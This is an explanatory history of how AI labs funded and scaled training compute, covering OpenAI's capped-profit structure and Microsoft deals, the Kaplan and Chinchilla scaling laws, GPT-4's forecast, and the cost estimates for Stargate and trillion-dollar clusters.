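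Musk's demands kept growing after he left OpenAI. In December 2018 Altman wrote to him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant next to Google. He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, writing, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

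### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

By then Altman was working on a different plan. In March 2018 he had been considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns limited to 50 times what they put in. A year later OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company, and said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. A draft that Altman sent to Musk included a franker statement: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit."

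Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

The cap was very high. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect, and that some people therefore considered the structure "limited" in name only. OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. According to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap had come down to single digits. The high first cap was an advantage in raising money, because it would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful.

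On July 22, 2019, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had pledged the same amount in 2015, but most of that money never arrived. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to develop new supercomputers together. OpenAI (2019) said that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, but that this would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

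The word "pre-AGI" had a legal meaning because Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces this condition through OpenAI's public statements until it apparently ended in April 2026.

Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI, and much of it would come back to Microsoft as payment for computing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said as much to the New York Times, according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, a second-hand summary of the interview. As with its 2016 discount, Microsoft used its cloud computers to tie a promising laboratory to it, but this time it stood to earn a return on OpenAI's success.

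Altman did not think the money would last. In October 2019 he told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Fortune (2019) noted for comparison that the charity United Way raised $4.6 billion a year.

### The Charter and GPT-2

The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018 while OpenAI's leaders were looking for money, warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

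This was a stronger promise than anything in the founding emails, which had proposed limits only on releasing technology. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The draft in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not be enough. It adds that OpenAI expects to need substantial resources. Until a suitable rival was close to AGI, the Charter gave OpenAI a reason to build larger models.

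OpenAI kept the promise in its new legal structure. When it announced OpenAI LP, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors got nothing. OpenAI no longer mentions stepping aside for another project in the principles it published in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026).

In April 2018 Zilis reported that the Dota program's sharp improvement was adding to worries at OpenAI that AGI might arrive sooner than people there had thought. The emails give no sign that anyone proposed smaller experiments as a result.

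OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It acted on such concerns in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first released only a version with less than a tenth as many parameters. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and complained that they could not check its results without the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

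The staged release delayed the full distribution of a finished model by nine months but did not slow down training. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented half a year later, had more than 100 times as many parameters.

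## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws make the return on computing predictable

When Sutskever and Karpathy argued for larger clusters in 2017 and 2018, they could point to past successes but could not say how much better a model would become if a laboratory spent ten times as much on training it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* offered an answer in January 2020. A team led by Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's Sam McCandlish found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows.

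### From 768 parameters to 1.5 billion

The team trained transformers of many sizes on text from about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2. These counts leave out the parameters that turn words into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The team also varied the amount of text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

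A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent.

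The central result relates this loss to the training compute, C:

> Loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, whose value has no fundamental meaning because it depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and chooses the best model size for each budget. Under those conditions, it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Similar laws relate the loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, as long as nothing else limits the model's performance.

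The details of the design mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size. A laboratory that had chosen the transformer could therefore estimate its results from its computing budget alone.

### What ten times the computing buys

Ten times as much computing (C) multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the probability the model typically assigns to the right token would rise from 5.0 to 6.9 percent.

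The next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by another 11 percent, but costs ten times as much. If a run costs $2 million, the first increase raises the cost to $20 million and the second to $200 million, unless computing gets cheaper. Together, the two increases lower the loss by 21 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

These are poor returns by most standards, but a laboratory could now estimate them before spending the money. The estimate depended on the curve continuing, and Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain why it should. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, still treats such laws as local descriptions of data rather than universal theorems. The curve must also flatten eventually, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

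Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They advised laboratories with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

### GPT-3

OpenAI followed this advice. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Training it took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The rule ignores attention, which a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, but attention usually adds less than 10 percent.

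The paper's list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to guide the choice of its size and data. It describes Sutskever, who in 2016 had ranked ideas above computing clusters, as an early advocate of scaling up such models.

OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As predicted, the loss continued to follow the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

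Larger models were also more useful. Developers had usually needed thousands of examples to fine-tune a language model for each new task. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks when given an instruction and a few dozen examples, with no further training. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 76 percent without examples, 8 points above the previous record, and 86 percent with them. Two earlier models had differed by only 1.5 points on the test although one was twice the size of the other, and some researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". But on ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored only 34 to 40 percent, and guessing would score about 33.

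*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected performance to keep improving with much larger models. One compared the project to a particle accelerator experiment, as Sutskever had done in his 2017 email to Musk.

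GPT-3 took a large amount of computing to train, but its amortized cost of about $2 million was tiny compared with Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Still, after a software bug left some test questions in the training data, Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining was not feasible because of the cost.

### The pause in the largest runs

GPT-3 did not start an immediate spending race. In a 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled. Lyzhov counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Returning to OpenAI's old trend line would have taken a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3, and Lyzhov estimated that such a run would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

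Growth remained slow for some months after that. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. The rule of six gives a training compute of about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's total. At OpenAI's old rate of doubling every 3.4 months, the largest runs would have grown about 32-fold in the 17 months between the two models.

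Sevilla and colleagues suggested several possible causes. Chips were scarce during the pandemic, and in 2021 some GPUs sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. Splitting a huge model across many chips required specialized engineers. Budgets may also have reached their limits, and some companies may have kept their largest models secret.

The pause also looks longer because DeepMind spent far more on AlphaGo Zero in 2017 than the field was ready to spend regularly. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II), and $4.6 million for GPT-3. When they left out AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, the compute of record-setting models grew about as fast after 2015 as before.

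These figures also bear on why OpenAI, rather than Google or DeepMind, made the first large bet on scaling laws. Google and DeepMind clearly had the hardware and were willing to use it. Lyzhov estimated that Google's chatbot Meena, from early 2020, had used 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of GPT-3's total. This figure may be too high, because a commenter found that another estimate in the post had confused TPU chips with larger TPU boards. Google's largest T5 language model was trained on a trillion tokens, over three times as many as GPT-3, but it had only 11 billion parameters and used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

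Google and DeepMind were spending heavily on games, a chatbot and smaller text models. We cannot tell from the costs why they chose these projects. OpenAI probably had an advantage because the people who had worked out the scaling law were helping to design its next model.

Some analysts still thought the slowdown was real at the end of 2023. In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) found that a bent line fitted the largest runs far better than a straight one. Lohn also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and suggested diminishing returns as the likely cause.

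Growth was slower than in the 2010s, but the pause was over. GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, not far short of the hundredfold run that Lyzhov had described. Its amortized cost was about $40 million, well below Lyzhov's cost range.

### Chinchilla and the right size for a model

By then DeepMind had found that laboratories were dividing their compute badly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

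> Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model must halve the data. The best choice is the point where a slightly larger model would reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as the lost data would increase the training penalty. Calling the exponents α (for size) and β (for data), this gives:

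> Best model size grows in proportion to C^(β ÷ (α + β))

The fitted exponents imply that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power of 0.46, and two other methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. Under the new estimates, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about three times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the learning rate, which developers normally lower toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through longer ones. That loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, because the learning rate has not yet fallen as far. Many of their models were also very small, and the best division of compute appears to shift as models grow.

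To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. Expert forecasters had predicted that the best model would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run than Gopher, because the cost of each answer rises with the number of parameters.

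This was the only full-scale comparison, and Hoffmann and colleagues had also made small changes to the training method. But they had predicted the outcome, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

The result made it cheaper to reach a given level of performance, but much more expensive to train a model of a given size. Lohn estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would cost about $650 million under the new approach, compared with $25 million under the earlier one, though the model would be far more capable. Training it would take about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as GPT-3 used, so laboratories had to look for data as well as chips.

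The correction also largely resolved a problem that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted. They expected data to grow so slowly that their law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and training GPT-3 used more than a third of that amount four months later. If data instead grows with the square root of compute, the data law gives an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or 0.048, almost the same as the 0.050 in the compute law, so the two predictions stay close together.

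### The error in the published formula

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but the formula published with it implied that about 70 would have been best. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the discrepancy. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph, using the position of each point for model size and compute and its color for the loss. Their fit was:

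> Loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

This gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla and with DeepMind's two other methods. The original uncertainty ranges were also suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably made fewer than 500.

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the fit was wrong because their program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the values so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate. The practical advice still held, but anyone who had planned a run with the published formula would have chosen too small a model.

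The corrected formula explains why Chinchilla did better:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Making the model smaller cost 0.03, but the additional data gained almost 0.06.

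### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the result of its next large run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their losses:

> Loss = a × C^b + c

Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without looking at its early results, the researchers extended the curve to GPT-4's full compute. The forecast of its loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data, was highly accurate.

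One ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 used. At GPT-4's amortized cost per operation, the largest of these small runs would have cost about $4,000. The whole series and the work of making training behave the same way at every size each cost more, but still little compared with an $800 million cluster.

As Lohn pointed out, funders could use a forecast to learn something about a model's performance before deciding whether to build it. OpenAI explained that extensive tuning is not feasible on a run as large as GPT-4's, so the developer has to settle most choices on smaller models. A reliable scaling curve shows whether those choices will still work at full size and gives engineers a standard for checking the final model.

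OpenAI made the GPT-4 forecast after the training run had started, so it could not have justified buying GPT-4's cluster. The forecast was more valuable as evidence for the next investment. Outsiders could not use OpenAI's curve to plan their own runs because OpenAI did not publish the compute figures or the constants.

OpenAI also predicted the share of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, a measure closer to practical usefulness. It based the predictions on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered them before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the sixth, which contained the easiest problems.

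Lohn converted this curve into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million. A $10 million model would solve about 64 percent of the problems and a $100 million model about 74 percent. If the curve continued, a trillion-dollar model would solve about 91 percent. But programmers had already reached 94 percent by adapting GPT-4. A funder could therefore see the curve as a reason to spend less on the next model and more on using the current one well.

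### Loss and usefulness

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a lower loss might not make a model better at the tasks people care about, and that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability. Chinchilla illustrates how hard it is to infer ability from loss. Its predicted loss was only about 1 percent lower than Gopher's, but its score on the exam questions was 7.6 percentage points higher.

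Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Lohn argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model solving a multiplication problem gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent, and at 0.95 it reaches 60 percent. The model's skill has improved gradually, but a test that accepts only complete answers would show almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise.

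This explanation helps a forecaster who knows which small skills a task requires and can measure them in small models. It helps less with tasks that nobody has broken down this way, such as writing a best-selling novel or original malware. Even a clear trend can mislead. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a decision was sensible given what was known at the time, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well.

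In 2021, a commenter on Lyzhov's post objected that research money is finite, so an even larger model would need either to earn revenue or to serve an experiment that required its size. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 by then, but a scaling law could not predict how many people would pay for a better model.

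## Late 2022 to 2024: from ChatGPT to plans for hundred-billion-dollar clusters

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could chat with a descendant of GPT-3. The company had finished training GPT-4 three months earlier but was still testing it. According to New York Times reporting that Willison (2023) summarized, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by competitors, and its success came as a surprise.

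The bank UBS used traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that this made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The New York Times gave a lower figure, more than 30 million users, from two people who knew OpenAI's numbers. Willison considered the Times figure more reliable, because Similarweb relies partly on information collected by browser extensions.

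By either count, tens of millions of people wanted to use a language model, and OpenAI now needed chips to serve them as well as to train its next model.

### Microsoft's ten billion dollars

In January 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment without naming the sum. Microsoft (2023) promised to spend more on specialized supercomputers for OpenAI's research, and OpenAI (2023) stressed that it remained a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. Court proceedings three years later revealed that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

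ChatGPT's success must have made the $10 billion easier to justify, but Microsoft's interest was older. In an internal email from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Satya Nadella worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft, The Next Web reported from the trial.

Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). By the time of the trial, a Microsoft executive put the company's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. That was less than it had invested, so its gain still depended on the value of its stake in OpenAI.

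### Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google had invented the transformer and built chatbots, but had not opened one to the general public. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, according to the New York Times, and in February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard. In April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind, two labs that had developed large models separately. The merged lab introduced its first Gemini models in December. Capital expenditure at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $53 billion in 2024.

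Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had no parent company. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that, according to a document for investors, Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and expected to spend $1 billion on its next model over 18 months. Anthropic also argued in the document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

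By September, Anthropic was raising billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, according to Fortune (2023). Amazon promised up to $4 billion. It initially paid $1.25 billion, almost three times Anthropic's computing bill for 2023, and added the rest in March 2024. Amazon also became Anthropic's main cloud provider, as Microsoft had for OpenAI, so some of the money would return to Amazon.

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, each about 130 times what he had given OpenAI.

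This competition quickly drove up sales of AI hardware. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew from about $14 billion a year to about $90 billion a year within one year, according to Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024). Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

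### The call for a six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

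The signatories wanted to limit training itself, whereas OpenAI's founders had proposed limits on releasing technology. In support, the signatories cited OpenAI's statement a month earlier that leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of the computing used for new models, and said that this point had come.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and later built one of the world's largest clusters.

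The six months in which the signatories wanted training to stop ended in September 2023. No company had released a model in that time that clearly used more training compute than GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's total. Google must have done at least part of the work on it during those six months.

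The absence of larger models is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Laboratories were waiting for H100s or installing them, and the letter had not asked anyone to stop buying chips.

### The reported Stargate site

In March 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data center that could cost as much as $100 billion. It would contain a supercomputer called Stargate and open in 2028. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relays that Stargate was the last of five phases. The companies were in the third phase, and Microsoft was working on a smaller supercomputer for the fourth, planned for about 2026. The whole plan could cost more than $115 billion, over three times Microsoft's capital expenditure in the previous year.

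The evidence for the sum was thin, coming from one person who had spoken to Altman and another who had seen some of Microsoft's initial cost estimates. Microsoft would probably pay. Its spokesperson did not comment directly on the plan, and OpenAI did not immediately respond. The companies never announced the site in this form, although OpenAI reused the name in January 2025 for its $500 billion program with other partners.

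### Altman's trillions

Altman was also looking for money to make more chips. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he hoped to raise $8–10 billion. A month later the Journal reported a figure of $5–7 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

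Altman denied having said that OpenAI was raising this sum. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that his post joking about needing eight trillion was a response to misinformation (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). But he also called computing "the currency of the future" and wanted the world to invest heavily in it.

A New York Times investigation that September, reprinted in Oman Observer's *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), gives a fuller account based on nine people close to the talks. Two people briefed on Altman's visit to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, said he told its executives that his vision, which included 36 chip plants and additional data centers, would take $7 trillion and many years. The executives found this so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro". At the highest price the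 article gives for a plant, $43 billion, all 36 would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion must have been for other things.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had never considered projects worth trillions and was exploring investments of hundreds of billions. The nine people also said the plans were for hundreds of billions, but that Altman had scaled them down to that amount. Nobody had settled who would pay or what they would build.

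Altman presented a more concrete proposal at the White House in September 2024. OpenAI wanted new American data centers that would each cost $100 billion, hold two million AI chips and draw 5 gigawatts of power. That is the output of about five nuclear reactors, and about as much power as The Information estimated Microsoft's entire cloud business was drawing at the end of 2023. When OpenAI told Japanese officials that it was looking for 5 gigawatts, one of them laughed. The head of Constellation Energy, a power company, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of the data centers, according to Fortune (2024).

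### Amodei's sequence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known forecast of rising training costs. It appears in interviews published or reported by a16z, a venture capital firm, The Decoder, Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The sums were similar each time, but the dates and units changed:

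| Interview | Models already available | Next step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $100 million | about $1 billion in 2024 | several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 |
| April 2024 | about $100 million | nearly $1 billion for models then in training | $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| Mid-2024 | about $100 million | about $1 billion for models then in training | $10 billion or $100 billion between 2025 and 2027 |
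| November 2024 | about $1 billion, within a factor of three | a few billion in 2025 | above $10 billion in 2026; $100 billion clusters by 2027 |

In the first three interviews, Amodei talked about the cost of training a model. In November he talked about the "scale" at which companies operate, and his $100 billion figure referred to clusters. Since a training run uses up only a fraction of a cluster's value, a hundred-billion-dollar cluster is a much more modest prediction than a hundred-billion-dollar run.

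Amodei's forecasts of run costs rose faster than actual costs. Grok 4, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's table, cost about $500 million in July 2025, when he had expected several billion. Some of the gap may arise because he was counting development cost rather than the final run alone. He was describing his competitors' ambitions as well as his own company's, and none of these interviews included a commitment to spend anything.

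### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a long essay called *Situational Awareness* that a single training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion by about 2030. He was starting an investment firm focused on AI, so he had a financial interest in the boom. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the essay for a general audience, including his view that only a few hundred people understood what was coming.

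The method was simple. Aschenbrenner started with GPT-4's cluster, which he valued at about $500 million, and assumed that training compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year. He allowed about 1 kilowatt of power for each H100-equivalent. The last column of this table applies a later estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, from Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, to his power figures:

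| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Aschenbrenner's cost | Cost at $41 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million | $400 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | billions | $4 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions | $41 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions | $410 billion |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | over $1 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

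His cost estimates look accurate until the last row. There he assumed that the computing a dollar buys would increase by about 35 percent a year, while the power needed for each unit of computing stayed the same. If a gigawatt still costs $41 billion in 2030, the cluster in that row will cost four times his estimate. It would also use more than 20 percent of US electricity production.

Aschenbrenner called these figures rough and thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. His 2026 figure for the size of a single site has proved about right. The largest known AI data center, xAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

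### Colossus and the existing trend

xAI's first Colossus was among the largest AI clusters of 2024. xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days (Galileo Research, 2026) and began training on them in July. The cluster drew roughly 150 megawatts. Aschenbrenner estimated that an H100 cost about $25,000 and that chips made up about half the cost of a cluster, which would put the cost of Colossus at about $5 billion.

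This agrees with the New York Times, which reported that OpenAI's proposed $100 billion sites would cost about 20 times as much as the most powerful data centers at the time. In March, The Information had reported that Stargate would cost 100 times as much as "some of the biggest existing data centers", but most of those were not AI clusters of this kind.

A twentyfold increase in four years was close to the existing trend. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading clusters had grown by a factor of 1.9 each year. If computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a $100 billion site, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, Stargate would have contained about $68 billion of it. Starting from Colossus, which had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, the trend reaches that level in late 2028, the year planned for Stargate. Amodei's date of 2027 was a year or more ahead of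 the trend. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster was much further ahead, since Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system of June 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware.

### What $100 billion buys

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimated the cost of an AI campus that draws 200 megawatts. It comes to $8.2 billion, so $100 billion would pay for about twelve of them:

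> $100 billion ÷ $41 billion per gigawatt ≈ 2.4 gigawatts

| | 200-megawatt campus | $100 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
| Data center building and its systems | $2.2 billion | $27 billion |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $5 billion |
| Racks | 1,170 | 14,300 |
| GPUs | 84,000 | 1.03 million |

Each rack holds 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, costs about $4 million and draws about 142 kilowatts. Cooling and other losses add a fifth to the power the computers use. Running constantly, the site would consume about 21 terawatt-hours a year, as much as two million American households use.

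A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 at the precision commonly used in training, so the site would have the computing capacity of about 2.6 million H100s. If it ran at 40 percent of its peak speed for three months, it could complete a training run of about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly 400 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 16 times that of Grok 4.

The training run itself would cost far less than $100 billion. At the depreciation rate used for GPT-4, $68 billion of new equipment would lose 8 percent of its value, or $5.5 billion, in three months. Electricity would add a few hundred million dollars.

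In 2024, OpenAI expected $100 billion to buy two million chips and 5 gigawatts of capacity. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, 5 gigawatts would cost $205 billion, about twice as much. OpenAI's figures looked optimistic even in 2024. Jensen Huang had just said that Nvidia's forthcoming B200 chip would cost $30,000–40,000, so two million of them would have cost $60–80 billion before any spending on servers, networks, buildings or power. Huang has since estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, in which case $100 billion buys only 2 gigawatts.

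### Why building time began to matter

Until about 2024, a developer that needed a larger cluster could usually fit more chips into an existing data center. *Steel, Servers and Power*, a 2024 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of going from 15,000 GPUs to 25,000. Developers were now aiming for 300,000, which required a new building. Producing a model had taken 6 to 12 months, and construction would add 18 to 24 months before training could start.

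In a typical project, a property developer buys land and secures power. It offers a technology company a lease of 15 or 20 years, worth $2–10 billion in total, and borrows money against the signed lease. Lenders look mainly at whether a tenant such as Microsoft can pay, so they don't need to judge demand for AI. Construction then takes about two years, and the GPUs are installed near the end.

Colossus was an exception because xAI found a large empty building and brought in gas turbines for initial power. Few such buildings exist, and none could hold a $100 billion cluster. Epoch AI now estimates that gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build. The reported phases of the Microsoft plan are also two years apart, with one machine for 2026 and the next for 2028.

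Companies can still release models more often than every two years, because they can improve a model without a larger cluster and start one site before finishing another. But a developer that opened a new site every two years would have to increase its training compute 25-fold each time to keep up with the fivefold annual growth. Longer training runs could provide part of that increase.

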